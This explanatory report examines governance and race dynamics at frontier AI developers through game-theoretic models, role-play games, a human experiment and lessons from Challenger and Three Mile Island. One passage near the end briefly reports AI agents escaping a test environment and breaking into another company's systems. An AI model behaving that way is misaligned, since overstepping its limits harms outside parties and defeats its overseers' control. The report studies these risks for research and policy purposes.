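# Governance and coordination failures in AI companies as a safety risk

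## How an AI developer makes its decisions, and how they can go wrong

Governance and coordination failures in AI companies are cases in which a company builds or releases an unsafe AI system because of the way people make decisions, even though somebody knew how to do better. Governance covers who in a company may decide, which rules they must follow and who can overrule them. Coordination covers how companies and governments respond to one another. Both differ from technical alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue their developers' intended aims. Alignment research may produce a way to make a system safer, but somebody in a company still has to fund it, allow time for it and act on the results.

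This report covers AI developers, the companies that train AI models, and especially frontier developers, which train the most capable ones. Frontier developers include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). People commonly call the competition between them a race. Each gains by being first, so each has a reason to spend less time or money on safety.

Many experts regard the race as a danger in its own right. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 kinds of AI risk. Over three rounds, the experts read one another's anonymous reasons and could change their answers. They rated "competitive dynamics", meaning a race among developers or states that makes the release of unsafe systems more likely, at 3.49 on a five-point scale of severity, tied with dangerous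 AI capabilities for the highest score. Assuming no new safeguards, they gave an average estimate of 16.6% for the chance that competitive dynamics would cause a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. With practical safeguards, the estimate was no higher than 10%, so they apparently thought such measures would help. Saeri and colleagues caution that these figures summarise beliefs. The figures also cover companies and states together, so they are a poor guide to how much danger comes from company decisions alone.

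### From training to release

Suppose the chief executive and a handful of senior managers at an ordinary frontier developer decide to train a new model. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, recounts that performance has risen predictably with the computing power used in training. The managers can therefore forecast roughly how capable the model will be overall, but they do not know which particular dangerous skills it will have. They stand to gain a better product than their rivals have and easier access to capital. They may also already owe so much for computing power that they have a strong reason to keep using it. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the company's filing for a stock market listing, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly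 $800 billion.

Once the model exists, a testing team looks for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers or helping somebody make a biological weapon. The team works under a safety framework, the developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model becomes dangerous. The framework sets capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that should trigger stronger safeguards. Anthropic (2026), looking back on the framework it introduced in 2023, describes this principle as "if-then". For example, if a model passes a set level of ability in biology, the company adds stricter protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of Anthropic's.

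The testers know more about the model's dangers than anyone else in the company, but their findings can still be unclear. Anthropic's models eventually passed most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results didn't establish that the risk was high. The company then supported a long laboratory trial, which was also inconclusive, partly because stronger models had appeared by the time such studies finished. Anthropic says it added the safeguards anyway in doubtful cases. A less careful company could treat the same result as permission to go on. The testers also don't profit from caution, because it delays a launch on which their colleagues' bonuses, and perhaps the value of their own shares, depend.

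The developer's own engineers may start using the model before its public release. Research managers decide on this internal deployment, and they have little reason to wait, since the model writes code and helps build its successor. In Mowshowitz's interpretation, Anthropic's core business plan depends on AI improving AI in this way, and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. Staff who work with the model every day may notice odd behaviour that the tests missed. Outsiders may not know that the model exists, and a rule that takes effect only at public release does not cover internal use before then.

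The chief executive makes the last decision, whether to sell the model, though in some companies a board committee can stop the sale. By then the test results reach the chief executive as a page or two of summary, alongside a sales forecast and any news or rumours of a rival's launch. Release immediately brings revenue, new customers and, for a listed company, perhaps a higher share price. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot recall them. It can later withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, although someone may already have used it to do harm.

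### One accident, two explanations

Three months after the release, criminals use the model to find unknown flaws in hospital software and shut down a dozen hospitals. What went wrong at the developer?

Perhaps the testers looked for this skill but missed it because they gave the model simpler tools than the criminals did. Goemans and colleagues call this an "elicitation failure", meaning that the developer fails to draw out an ability the model has when it is set up well. They expect the problem to grow, because outsiders can add tools, extra computing time or restricted data after the developer finishes testing. As an example of what tools can do, they cite Big Sleep, a Google DeepMind system that combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger. It was the first such system to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability.

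Alternatively, the testers might have found the skill, reported it and recommended a filter that would take six weeks to fit, and the company might have released the model on the planned date without it. The model and the damage to the hospitals are the same in both cases. A better test would have helped only in the first case, where missing the skill was a technical failure. Releasing the model despite the warning was an organisational failure, because the company already knew about the skill and had a remedy.

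Some failures are harder to classify as technical or organisational. If the developer installs the filter and criminals get round it, Goemans and colleagues would call this a "mitigation failure", which is also technical, provided the company had good grounds to trust the filter. If managers limit testing to five days to protect a launch date, and the testers miss a skill they would have found in twenty, they make a technical mistake for an organisational reason. We therefore have to ask both whether anybody in the company knew of the danger and whether somebody would have known if the company had spent time and money it could have spared.

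### Four sources of failure

One reason a company might release the model without the filter is a conflict of values. Its mission may be at odds with its profits, staff may want something different from their managers, and people may disagree about the danger. Suppose that after reading the hospital report, the head of safety puts the chance of a serious attack at one in ten and the head of sales puts it at one in a thousand. Part of this disagreement is about facts, and more testing might narrow it. But if both put the chance at one in ten and the head of sales still wanted to launch, no test would settle the matter, and someone would have to overrule one of them.

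Incentives can lead to the same release even when everyone agrees on the facts. The usual cause is an externality, a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision. Suppose an early launch earns the developer $2 billion and carries a 1% chance of an accident that does $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, more than the launch earns, so the launch is a net loss for the world. But the developer cannot lose more than it owns. If it is worth $50 billion, its expected loss from an accident is $500 million, which leaves it an expected gain of $1.5 billion from launching.

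Real companies are in a similar position. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic tells investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", while shareholders can lose no more money than the price of their shares. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues judged users and the general public the most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers and governments the most responsible for dealing with them. Saeri and colleagues call such a mismatch a form of moral hazard, a term that does not imply malice. Managers and staff are members of the public too, and may care a great deal about an accident, but the company's accounts include only the losses it would have to pay for.

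The decision process can also fail, either because a warning never reaches the person who decides or because that person is free to ignore it. For example, a tester might report that a model can break into hospital systems, a manager might summarize this as "some cyber findings, under review", and the chief executive might then approve the launch. Better reporting lines would get the full report to the chief executive, who might still launch if no rule requires anyone to wait. To stop a launch in that case, the company needs a rule or a veto. A capability threshold can serve as such a rule only if people can tell when a model has crossed it.

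Coordination can fail even between companies whose managers care about safety and hear every warning. Suppose two developers share a market worth 10, and each must choose between testing for three more months and launching immediately. If they make the same choice, each gets 5 from the market. If only one launches now, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. Every untested model on the market also costs each developer 2 in accidents. After accidents, each developer is left with 5 if both test and 1 if both launch now. If only one launches now, it is left with 6 and the other with 0.

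| | Rival tests | Rival launches now |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | 5 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| Developer launches now | 8 − 2 = 6 | 5 − 4 = 1 |

Launching now gives the developer one point more than holding back, whatever the rival does. The rival reasons in the same way, so both launch and each gets 1 point when it could have had 5. This is a collective action problem because each does better by launching, even though all would be better off if all held back. The conclusion can change with other numbers. A developer that expected a large enough loss from its own accidents would test regardless of what its rival did.

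The problem makes it harder for a developer to keep a unilateral commitment, which is a promise to do something whatever its competitors do. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its framework to separate the safeguards it plans to adopt regardless of others from those it recommends for the whole industry. It cited competition, but also said that one company may be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. Its example was a security standard meant to protect model weights from the most capable state hackers. The research organisation RAND had judged this standard "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community.

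### The companies' legal forms in late 2026

A company's legal form determines who appoints its directors and whose interests they may consider. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, controls OpenAI's for-profit arm, OpenAI Group PBC, and holds a significant stake in it. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must balance the owners' financial interests against a stated public purpose. However, OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General when it reorganised, *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), which requires its directors to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt a release that the company's risk thresholds would permit, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

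This formally allows a warning to be binding, but much depends on who sits on the committee. The AI policy publication Transformer noted at the time that the Foundation and the company had virtually identical boards, whose members largely deferred to the chief executive, Sam Altman. An earlier board had dismissed Altman in November 2023 and taken him back within days. Delaware's attorney general obtained some separation between the two boards. The terms in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gave OpenAI one year, until October 2026, to have at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, who do not sit on the company's board. In September 2026, the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) set out what OpenAI should publish so that the public and the attorneys general could better judge its progress.

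OpenAI still needs money. It filed confidential paperwork for a stock market listing in June 2026, with the timing undecided, and it was losing more than it earned (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). The Foundation that oversees the company isn't financially neutral, because its stake gains value when the company does well.

Anthropic is a single public benefit corporation with a trust beside it. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this legal form permits directors to weigh the public's interests but does not make them answerable to the public. The founders therefore created the Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its board. The company has had public shareholders since November 2026, when it completed an offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026).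 Those shareholders cannot outvote the founders. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the offering, states that one special share, owned by a company the seven founders set up, carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose.

This shields Anthropic from outside investors better than an ordinary listing would, but the founders still have their own money to consider. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts each founder's holding at about 240 million ordinary shares, worth some $20 billion at the offering price, although each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the Trust, and thinks the Trust looks like a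 good governance body but not an AI safety body. The board does have a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported.

Google DeepMind is part of Google, which belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary listed corporation. No charity or trust controls it, and the parent company's managers have the final say over its budget and launches. Because its parent is rich, the laboratory does not need to look for outside investors, but it is also tied to a business that wants the models for its search engine and cloud services.

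These arrangements don't bind competitors. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators unilaterally, but it will take the other steps to slow frontier development only if the rest of the industry does too.

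## Formal models and role-play games of competing developers

Companies can cut part of their safety work before a launch, such as a week of testing or a single safeguard, and how much they cut may depend on how close their rivals are. Researchers have studied this with mathematical models, in which they assume what each company wants and calculate what it will do, and with games in which people play the companies.

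### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so taking more precautions slows it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, which ends the race. If the winner's safety level is s, its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

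Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Here e stands for enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 a team is as happy for a rival to succeed as to succeed itself, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can win only by choosing a level below s − D. Its best winning choice is just below that level, which gives it an expected payoff of almost s − D. If it lets the leader win instead, the leader succeeds with probability s, and this is worth s(1 − e) to the second team. So the second team has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

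s(1 − e) ≥ s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing. It therefore chooses a safety level of D/e, or complete safety if D is at least as large as e. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. When D is smaller than e, the chance of disaster is 1 − D/e.

With a lead of D = 0.3, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.3 at e = 1, and the chance of disaster is 70%. At e = 0.5 it can maintain 0.6, and the chance falls to 40%. At e = 0.3 it takes every precaution. The leader is equally capable and knows equally well how to be safe in all three cases, which differ only in how much risk the second team would accept to beat it.

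Both teams in this model know the exact chance of disaster and would lose everything if it happened. At e = 1 the leader still accepts a 70% risk, because if it chose a safer option it would lose to a team that is taking no precautions.

### More teams and more information

To see how risk varies across many possible races, Armstrong and colleagues drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A large µ means that skill matters more than skimping on safety. They then compared teams that knew nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that knew only their own, and teams that knew everyone's. With e = 1 and µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

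| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually add risk because the best two tend to be closer together, and a team that is unlikely to win has less to lose by cutting safety. But extra teams can reduce risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%, because only weak teams take risks in that case and a weak team seldom beats four others. Later work supports the more usual result. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found, in their own model, that dividing an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed.

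Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that ignorance is always safest in their model. A team that knows a rival is just behind it has to cut safety to stay ahead, while a team with no information settles on a moderate level of safety. Their result on partial knowledge is less definite, because when e and µ are both small, it can be safer for teams to know everything than to know only about themselves.

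The teams in the model choose a safety level once and cannot respond to one another, so this result is only a limited argument against making companies disclose their progress. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that secrecy can hinder the trust an agreement would need.

### Conditions for cooperation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked what would make such an agreement rational. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. In their terms, a company cooperates if it keeps up an acceptable level of investment in safety, and defects if it doesn't. Let a be its payoff when both companies cooperate, b when it cooperates alone, c when it defects alone and d when both defect. If it thinks the other will cooperate with probability p, it should cooperate when

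pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

Askell and colleagues draw five conditions from this, each of which makes cooperation more likely:

- High trust: the company is more confident that the other will cooperate (a higher p).
- Shared upside: it gains more when both cooperate (a higher a).
- Low exposure: it loses less if it cooperates and the other doesn't (a higher b).
- Low advantage: it gains less by defecting on a cooperative rival (a lower c).
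- Shared downside: it does worse when both defect (a lower d).

For the two developers described earlier, who share a market worth 10, a is 5, b is 0, c is 6 and d is 1. The condition becomes 5p > 5p + 1, which is never true, so neither developer will test, however much it trusts the other. If customers avoid an untested product when a tested one is on sale, so that a lone early launch brings in only 4, the condition becomes 5p > 3p + 1. A developer will then test if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to test. If some customers will also pay extra for the tested product, raising b from 0 to 0.5, a probability above one third is enough. Trust can therefore matter a great deal, but only after something else has reduced the reward for defecting.

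In other industries, laws and markets discourage companies from neglecting safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety is that they bear more of the cost when a product fails. They expect these pressures to be weaker in AI, where buyers can't easily judge whether a system is safe and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it.

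They acknowledged limits to the argument. Being first may not be worth much in AI, since a later entrant can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. Companies also meet repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier than in a single round, because each can punish or reward the other later. However, a company might defect unintentionally, by failing to foresee the effects of a small safety budget.

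### Rivals who watch and respond

The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) have since built models in which firms do respond to one another. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to a full race. Safety research advances steadily in the background, more slowly than capability does in a full race. Whenever the more advanced firm's capability is ahead of safety, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. Until that happens, each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

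The outcome depends on how dangerous it is for firms to get ahead of safety research. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, mutual racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can advance no faster than safety research without government enforcement. At intermediate risk, both outcomes are stable, so two firms that expect each other to race will race, even though they could have held back. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, but firms may still race even when safety research advances almost as fast as they can.

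A risk that is low for the firms might alarm everyone else. Suppose that a full race makes both firms' profits grow by 10% a year and that safety research moves at half that speed, so firms that keep pace with it see profits grow by 5% a year. The formulas imply that two evenly matched firms are better off keeping pace with safety research forever than racing forever only if racing carries the equivalent of at least about a 5% chance of disaster each year. At 4%, both would prefer to race and would not want even an enforceable agreement to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits in a disaster, and they note that restraint would be easier if firms also cared about the harm to society.

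They disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about the effect of information. If a firm can hide new capabilities until it releases them, it can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, so it has more reason to break away. Openness helps because the rival can respond when the firm speeds up. Both effects could operate in a real race. News that a rival is close might frighten a company into cutting its tests this month, while regular disclosure might make a longer agreement possible.

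*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models competing firms that cannot start again once they stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and the risk eventually outweighs the gain from going further, both stop at some point, though possibly late. If firms learn of each other's stopping slowly enough, racing forever is also an equilibrium, and it ends in certain disaster. Learning sooner can also tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first, so faster information is not always better.

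### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

The race is a collective action problem only if the companies would all rather hold back together than race together. Game theorists call the two-player version a prisoner's dilemma. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 revision of Anthropic's safety framework, strongly denies that AI developers are in this position. He writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that some companies not far behind the frontier would see another company's pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning".

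This remark alone doesn't rule out a prisoner's dilemma. A developer that gets 6 points when its rival tests and 1 when its rival launches early would also welcome the rival's pause. Karnofsky needs the stronger claim that these companies would not hold back even if everyone else did. He made that claim in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. He argued that some people in the industry do not believe in the risks, and that others may accept them for a chance at the most successful business of all time. He expected progress to slow only slightly if everybody who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies, because others would take up the investment and much of the talent.

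Karnofsky has a stake in the answer because he works at Anthropic, his wife is its co-founder and president, and the argument makes it easier to defend the company's place in the race. In his 2026 post, he also declines to name the companies he has in mind, which makes the claim hard to check.

Some public statements by chief executives suggest otherwise. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so," and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. Fudenberg and Koh recount in their later paper that Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk voiced support after Amodei called for a slower pace in September. But executives give up little by saying this, and Karnofsky's argument requires only one or two unwilling companies close to the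 front.

The race model can include such a company if the second team ignores the danger and takes no precautions, whatever the leader does. The second team's score is then its full capability, and the leader can win only with a safety level below D. With D = 0.3, the chance of disaster is at least 70%, even at e = 0.5, where it was 40% against a rival who feared disaster. If the leader pauses, the careless team wins and disaster is certain. On these assumptions, Karnofsky is right that pausing alone does harm.

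However, the risk also depends on the size of the lead. A leader that is 0.8 ahead of the same careless team can hold the risk to about 20%. A company therefore can't justify cutting its safety work just by pointing to a reckless competitor. It also has to show that the competitor is close, and that doing the work it wants to cut would make it lose the lead.

Trust helps much less with a company that prefers a race to a general pause. In Askell and colleagues' terms, its d is higher than its a, so assurances that everyone else will test give it no reason to join them. Fines and liability could still change its behaviour, because they lower c and d even for managers who think the danger is imaginary. Karnofsky himself told 80,000 Hours that getting risk really low would require government policy and rules that everyone has to follow. His objection weakens the case for voluntary restraint,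 especially unilateral commitments, but not the case for regulation.

A false belief that a rival will never stop can also do damage. *Racing to Ruin* models two firms, each unsure whether the other is rational or will race whatever happens. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both firms are rational and would have stopped together. At intermediate levels of trust, they may either stop at once or race to ruin. An executive who tells colleagues that rivals will never stop may therefore make disaster more likely.

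*Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma for a different reason. It argues that racing toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that could match people across most kinds of work, is not even in the racer's own interest. It says that racing raises the chance of catastrophe, encourages opponents to race as well and may bring smaller gains than its supporters expect. If this is right, better evidence about the danger could persuade some companies not to race. But the unnamed companies Karnofsky describes would ignore such evidence or accept the risk anyway, if he is right about them. The dispute therefore depends on what particular executives believe and want, which a modeler has to assume.

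### Role-play games

In a role-play game, people use their own judgement to decide how competing developers act. The best documented example is Intelligence Rising, in which four teams play two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among branches of AI technology. Teams commit to their moves before seeing anyone else's, and can keep some moves secret. A facilitator decides what happens next. If a team develops the most advanced kind of AI, which could transform society as much as farming or the steam engine did, a dice roll usually determines whether it is safe.

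*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most of the games with existing groups had 8 to 12 players. Players included students, think tank staff and, in four games, people from AI companies. At least 39 games had some players who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

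When research was public, the company teams almost always began to race. They told the government teams how much safety mattered, put most of their own effort into capability, and tried to get governments to pay for the safety work. Near the end they rushed to do the missing safety research. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay. No team delayed because of imminent safety concerns, although many players knew the risks well.

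In a few games, teams agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI together. The facilitator could then ask each team in secret whether it would comply. If the teams had put more work into verification, the facilitator made cheating harder. Usually at least one team with substantial research resources defected. Games went better when governments cooperated early, or when the players paused before reaching the most advanced systems. Almost every game had somebody who championed safety, but this didn't guarantee a good ending.

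The game's design may partly explain why nobody delayed. Teams often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, when a player who waited would have no later turn in which to launch. A real company that delays a launch still exists the next month, with customers and a reputation to protect. The secret question about compliance may also have given players the idea of cheating. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, which makes the race in the game weak evidence that real companies would do the same.

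The record of the games is also thin. Three facilitators, who had helped design the game and co-wrote the paper, wrote down the patterns they remembered and then grouped them. They had filled in report forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They did not compare different versions of the rules, so nobody can tell from these games whether, say, a longer ending or better verification would have changed what the players did.

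### An experiment with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, varied one thing and kept the rest of the race the same. They paired people up, and each player chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

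Each Unsafe choice raised the chance of a setback for a player who won or tied. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which describes the same game with language models as players, explains that a setback wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. A player's risk was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on their group. For example, a player in the 60% group who chose Unsafe in six of nine rounds would cover 12 steps, against 9 for a player who was always safe, and would face a 40% risk of a setback.

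Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. They had also expected players' general attitude to risk, measured separately, to predict their choices, and it did not.

They then looked for other patterns in the choices of 338 participants. The clearest was that players tended to copy an opponent's unsafe choice. Among players who were level in the race and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. This fits Askell and colleagues' emphasis on trust, since these players seemed to treat their opponent's last move as a guide to what the opponent would do next.

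The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one further ahead was less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction, so being ahead did not make them more careful. Because Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, somebody needs to repeat the experiment with the new predictions fixed in advance.

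The experiment also leaves out the feature of AI that worries people most, which is that one developer's mistake could harm others. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster hurts every team, and a real one could also hurt people outside the race. We therefore cannot infer from the players' choices whether people in a race would take more or less care if their mistakes endangered others.

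### What assumed payoffs and volunteer players can show

Nobody has measured the lead or the enmity between two real developers on Armstrong and colleagues' scale. A lead of 0.3 doesn't correspond to three months or to a score on any test, so the 70% figure is not a forecast for any company. The model is artificial, but it is a consistent counterexample, so it refutes the idea that companies will take enough care as long as they understand the danger and stand to suffer from it themselves.

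Experiments with volunteers can show that ordinary people cut corners when an opponent does, even in a game with simple rules and a known risk, but not how often a chief executive would do the same. An executive has far more to gain and lose than a player, and has lawyers, a board and employees who may object. To find out how strong the effect is in practice, researchers would need to know whether developers shorten their tests when a rival is about to launch, and whether anyone inside the company has managed to stop them.

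## What past industrial disasters suggest about AI developers

Outsiders have rarely seen how an AI company decides whether to delay a launch. We know much more about how a few other organisations made similar decisions, because official investigators can demand internal documents and question the people involved after a major industrial accident. The best-documented case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts.

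Challenger's booster rockets came in segments, with rubber O-rings to stop hot gas from leaking through the joints. On the afternoon before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, learned that the night would be freezing. On a conference call that evening, they advised NASA not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), the coldest they had been on any earlier flight, because cold rubber might seal too slowly. NASA managers disputed the evidence. Thiokol's managers asked for time to confer and about thirty minutes later recommended launching, and the O-rings failed the next morning.

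### Calculated risk and accepted risk

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) concluded that Thiokol's managers had overruled their engineers "in order to accommodate a major customer". It also criticised the managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, who ran the booster project, for keeping serious problems to themselves. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the center, the Commission believed that the managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. Many people concluded that the managers had knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule. That would make them what sociologists call "amoral calculators", people who break a rule whenever the expected gain is larger than the expected penalty.

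The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the launch as a case of this kind. She gave up that idea after 13 months, when she found that the supposed rule violations complied with NASA's rules (Vaughan 2004, *Theorizing disaster*). For instance, after severe O-ring damage in 1985, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters, and the project manager waived it before each of the next six flights. Members of the Commission took "waive" to mean "ignore", but at NASA a waiver was a signed document recording that engineers had carried out an extra review and justified an exception.

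Vaughan found what she called the normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a practice that breaks safety norms because it has not yet caused a disaster. Engineers originally expected no hot gas to reach the O-rings. When gas burned one, they treated the damage as a danger, analysed it, decided that the ring had enough safety margin, officially accepted the risk and flew again. After a safe landing, the damage they had accepted became the standard for judging the next case. Managers made these decisions together with engineers, including those who later opposed the Challenger launch.

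The two explanations call for different remedies. A large enough fine might deter people who weigh the risks against the gains, but it won't deter people who sincerely believe they are being safe. The game-theoretic models of AI companies assume the first kind of person. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan accepts that some people do make such calculations, and cites the Ford executives who compared the cost of redesigning the Pinto with a dollar value for the lives a redesign would save. But she also cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, which found signs of such calculation in only two.

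Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who argued hardest against the launch, objected to Vaughan's account, telling her, "You make us sound like puppets." Allinson, in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, objects that she reduces the people involved to cogs and makes the disaster seem inevitable. They have a point about the final evening, when some people argued for waiting and others chose to go ahead. But the public record of that evening is lopsided. Of the 15 working engineers on the call, the Commission took testimony only from the seven who had opposed the launch. Vaughan found that all but one of Thiokol's engineers left the call expecting more damage to the O-rings but no catastrophe.

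### Four mechanisms and their claimed parallels in AI

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) draw four mechanisms from Vaughan's work and later research and argue that all four now operate in AI companies. They collected no new data on those companies, so the strength of each parallel depends on the works they cite for it.

The first mechanism, production pressure, leads people to treat safety work as a delay, until those who want to wait have to prove that waiting is necessary. Robert Lund, Thiokol's head of engineering, had presented the advice not to launch. During the break, a senior colleague told him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund later testified to the Presidential Commission that "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and that Thiokol couldn't. Barkett and colleagues say production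 pressure had reversed the burden of proof "progressively" over the years. But Lund and Boisjoly both testified that until that evening NASA had always wanted proof that it was safe to fly. If they were right, an organisation that has held demanding reviews for years can drop its standard in one urgent meeting.

Barkett and colleagues claim that the burden of proof has shifted in AI companies too. Three of the four works they cite for this date from 2018 or earlier, and one of those three is Armstrong and colleagues' mathematical model of a race. AI developers clearly compete, but the cited works don't show what anyone had to prove in a particular launch meeting.

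False assurance from earlier success means taking the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. The Presidential Commission found that the main booster joints had O-ring trouble on only one of the first nine shuttle flights, but on more than half of the next sixteen, the last of which was the Challenger disaster. Nobody at NASA had compiled these figures. In July 1985 the booster project assured Jesse Moore, NASA's head of space flight, that testing the joints for leaks at a higher pressure would reduce or eliminate the damage. The project had already tested four joints of one type at the higher pressure, and all four had been damaged. The Commission thought the test itself was a likely cause of the damage, because it blew holes in the putty that shielded the O-rings.

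The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette. Vaughan disagrees, because the engineers relied on measurements and calculations as well as past safe landings. This makes the case more worrying for AI companies, because they also do a lot of testing.

According to Barkett and colleagues, AI developers treat a model's good test scores and uneventful release as proof that both the model and the tests are sound, and then hold the next model to the same standard. They cite as a warning the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems. That was a containment failure, and it would be a case of normalization only if staff had seen smaller escapes before and come to accept them. There is also some evidence against the parallel, since Anthropic says it added safeguards when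 its biology tests were inconclusive, although no disaster had happened.

Structural secrecy is the loss of important information through the ordinary division of work, without anyone hiding it. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a relief valve stuck open and the operators misread the situation. The President's Commission found that such valves had stuck open nine times before at plants with reactors from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, which had not told its customers. In a very similar incident at one of these plants, Davis-Besse, in September 1977, the operators wrongly interfered with the emergency cooling, apparently because a gauge showed the water level rising. They were lucky, since the reactor was running at only 9% of full power and they shut off the leak after about 20 minutes. A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox then asked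 for clearer instructions to operators, 13 months before the accident at Three Mile Island, but the warning "fell between the cracks". The Commission thought that heeding it could have prevented the accident.

Information also got lost on its way up through NASA. Engineers argued for whole days over thick packets of charts at the lowest level of review, but by the top level the charts had shrunk to two pages and the discussion to ten minutes. The launch director and three other senior officials testified that they hadn't known about Thiokol's objections when Challenger took off.

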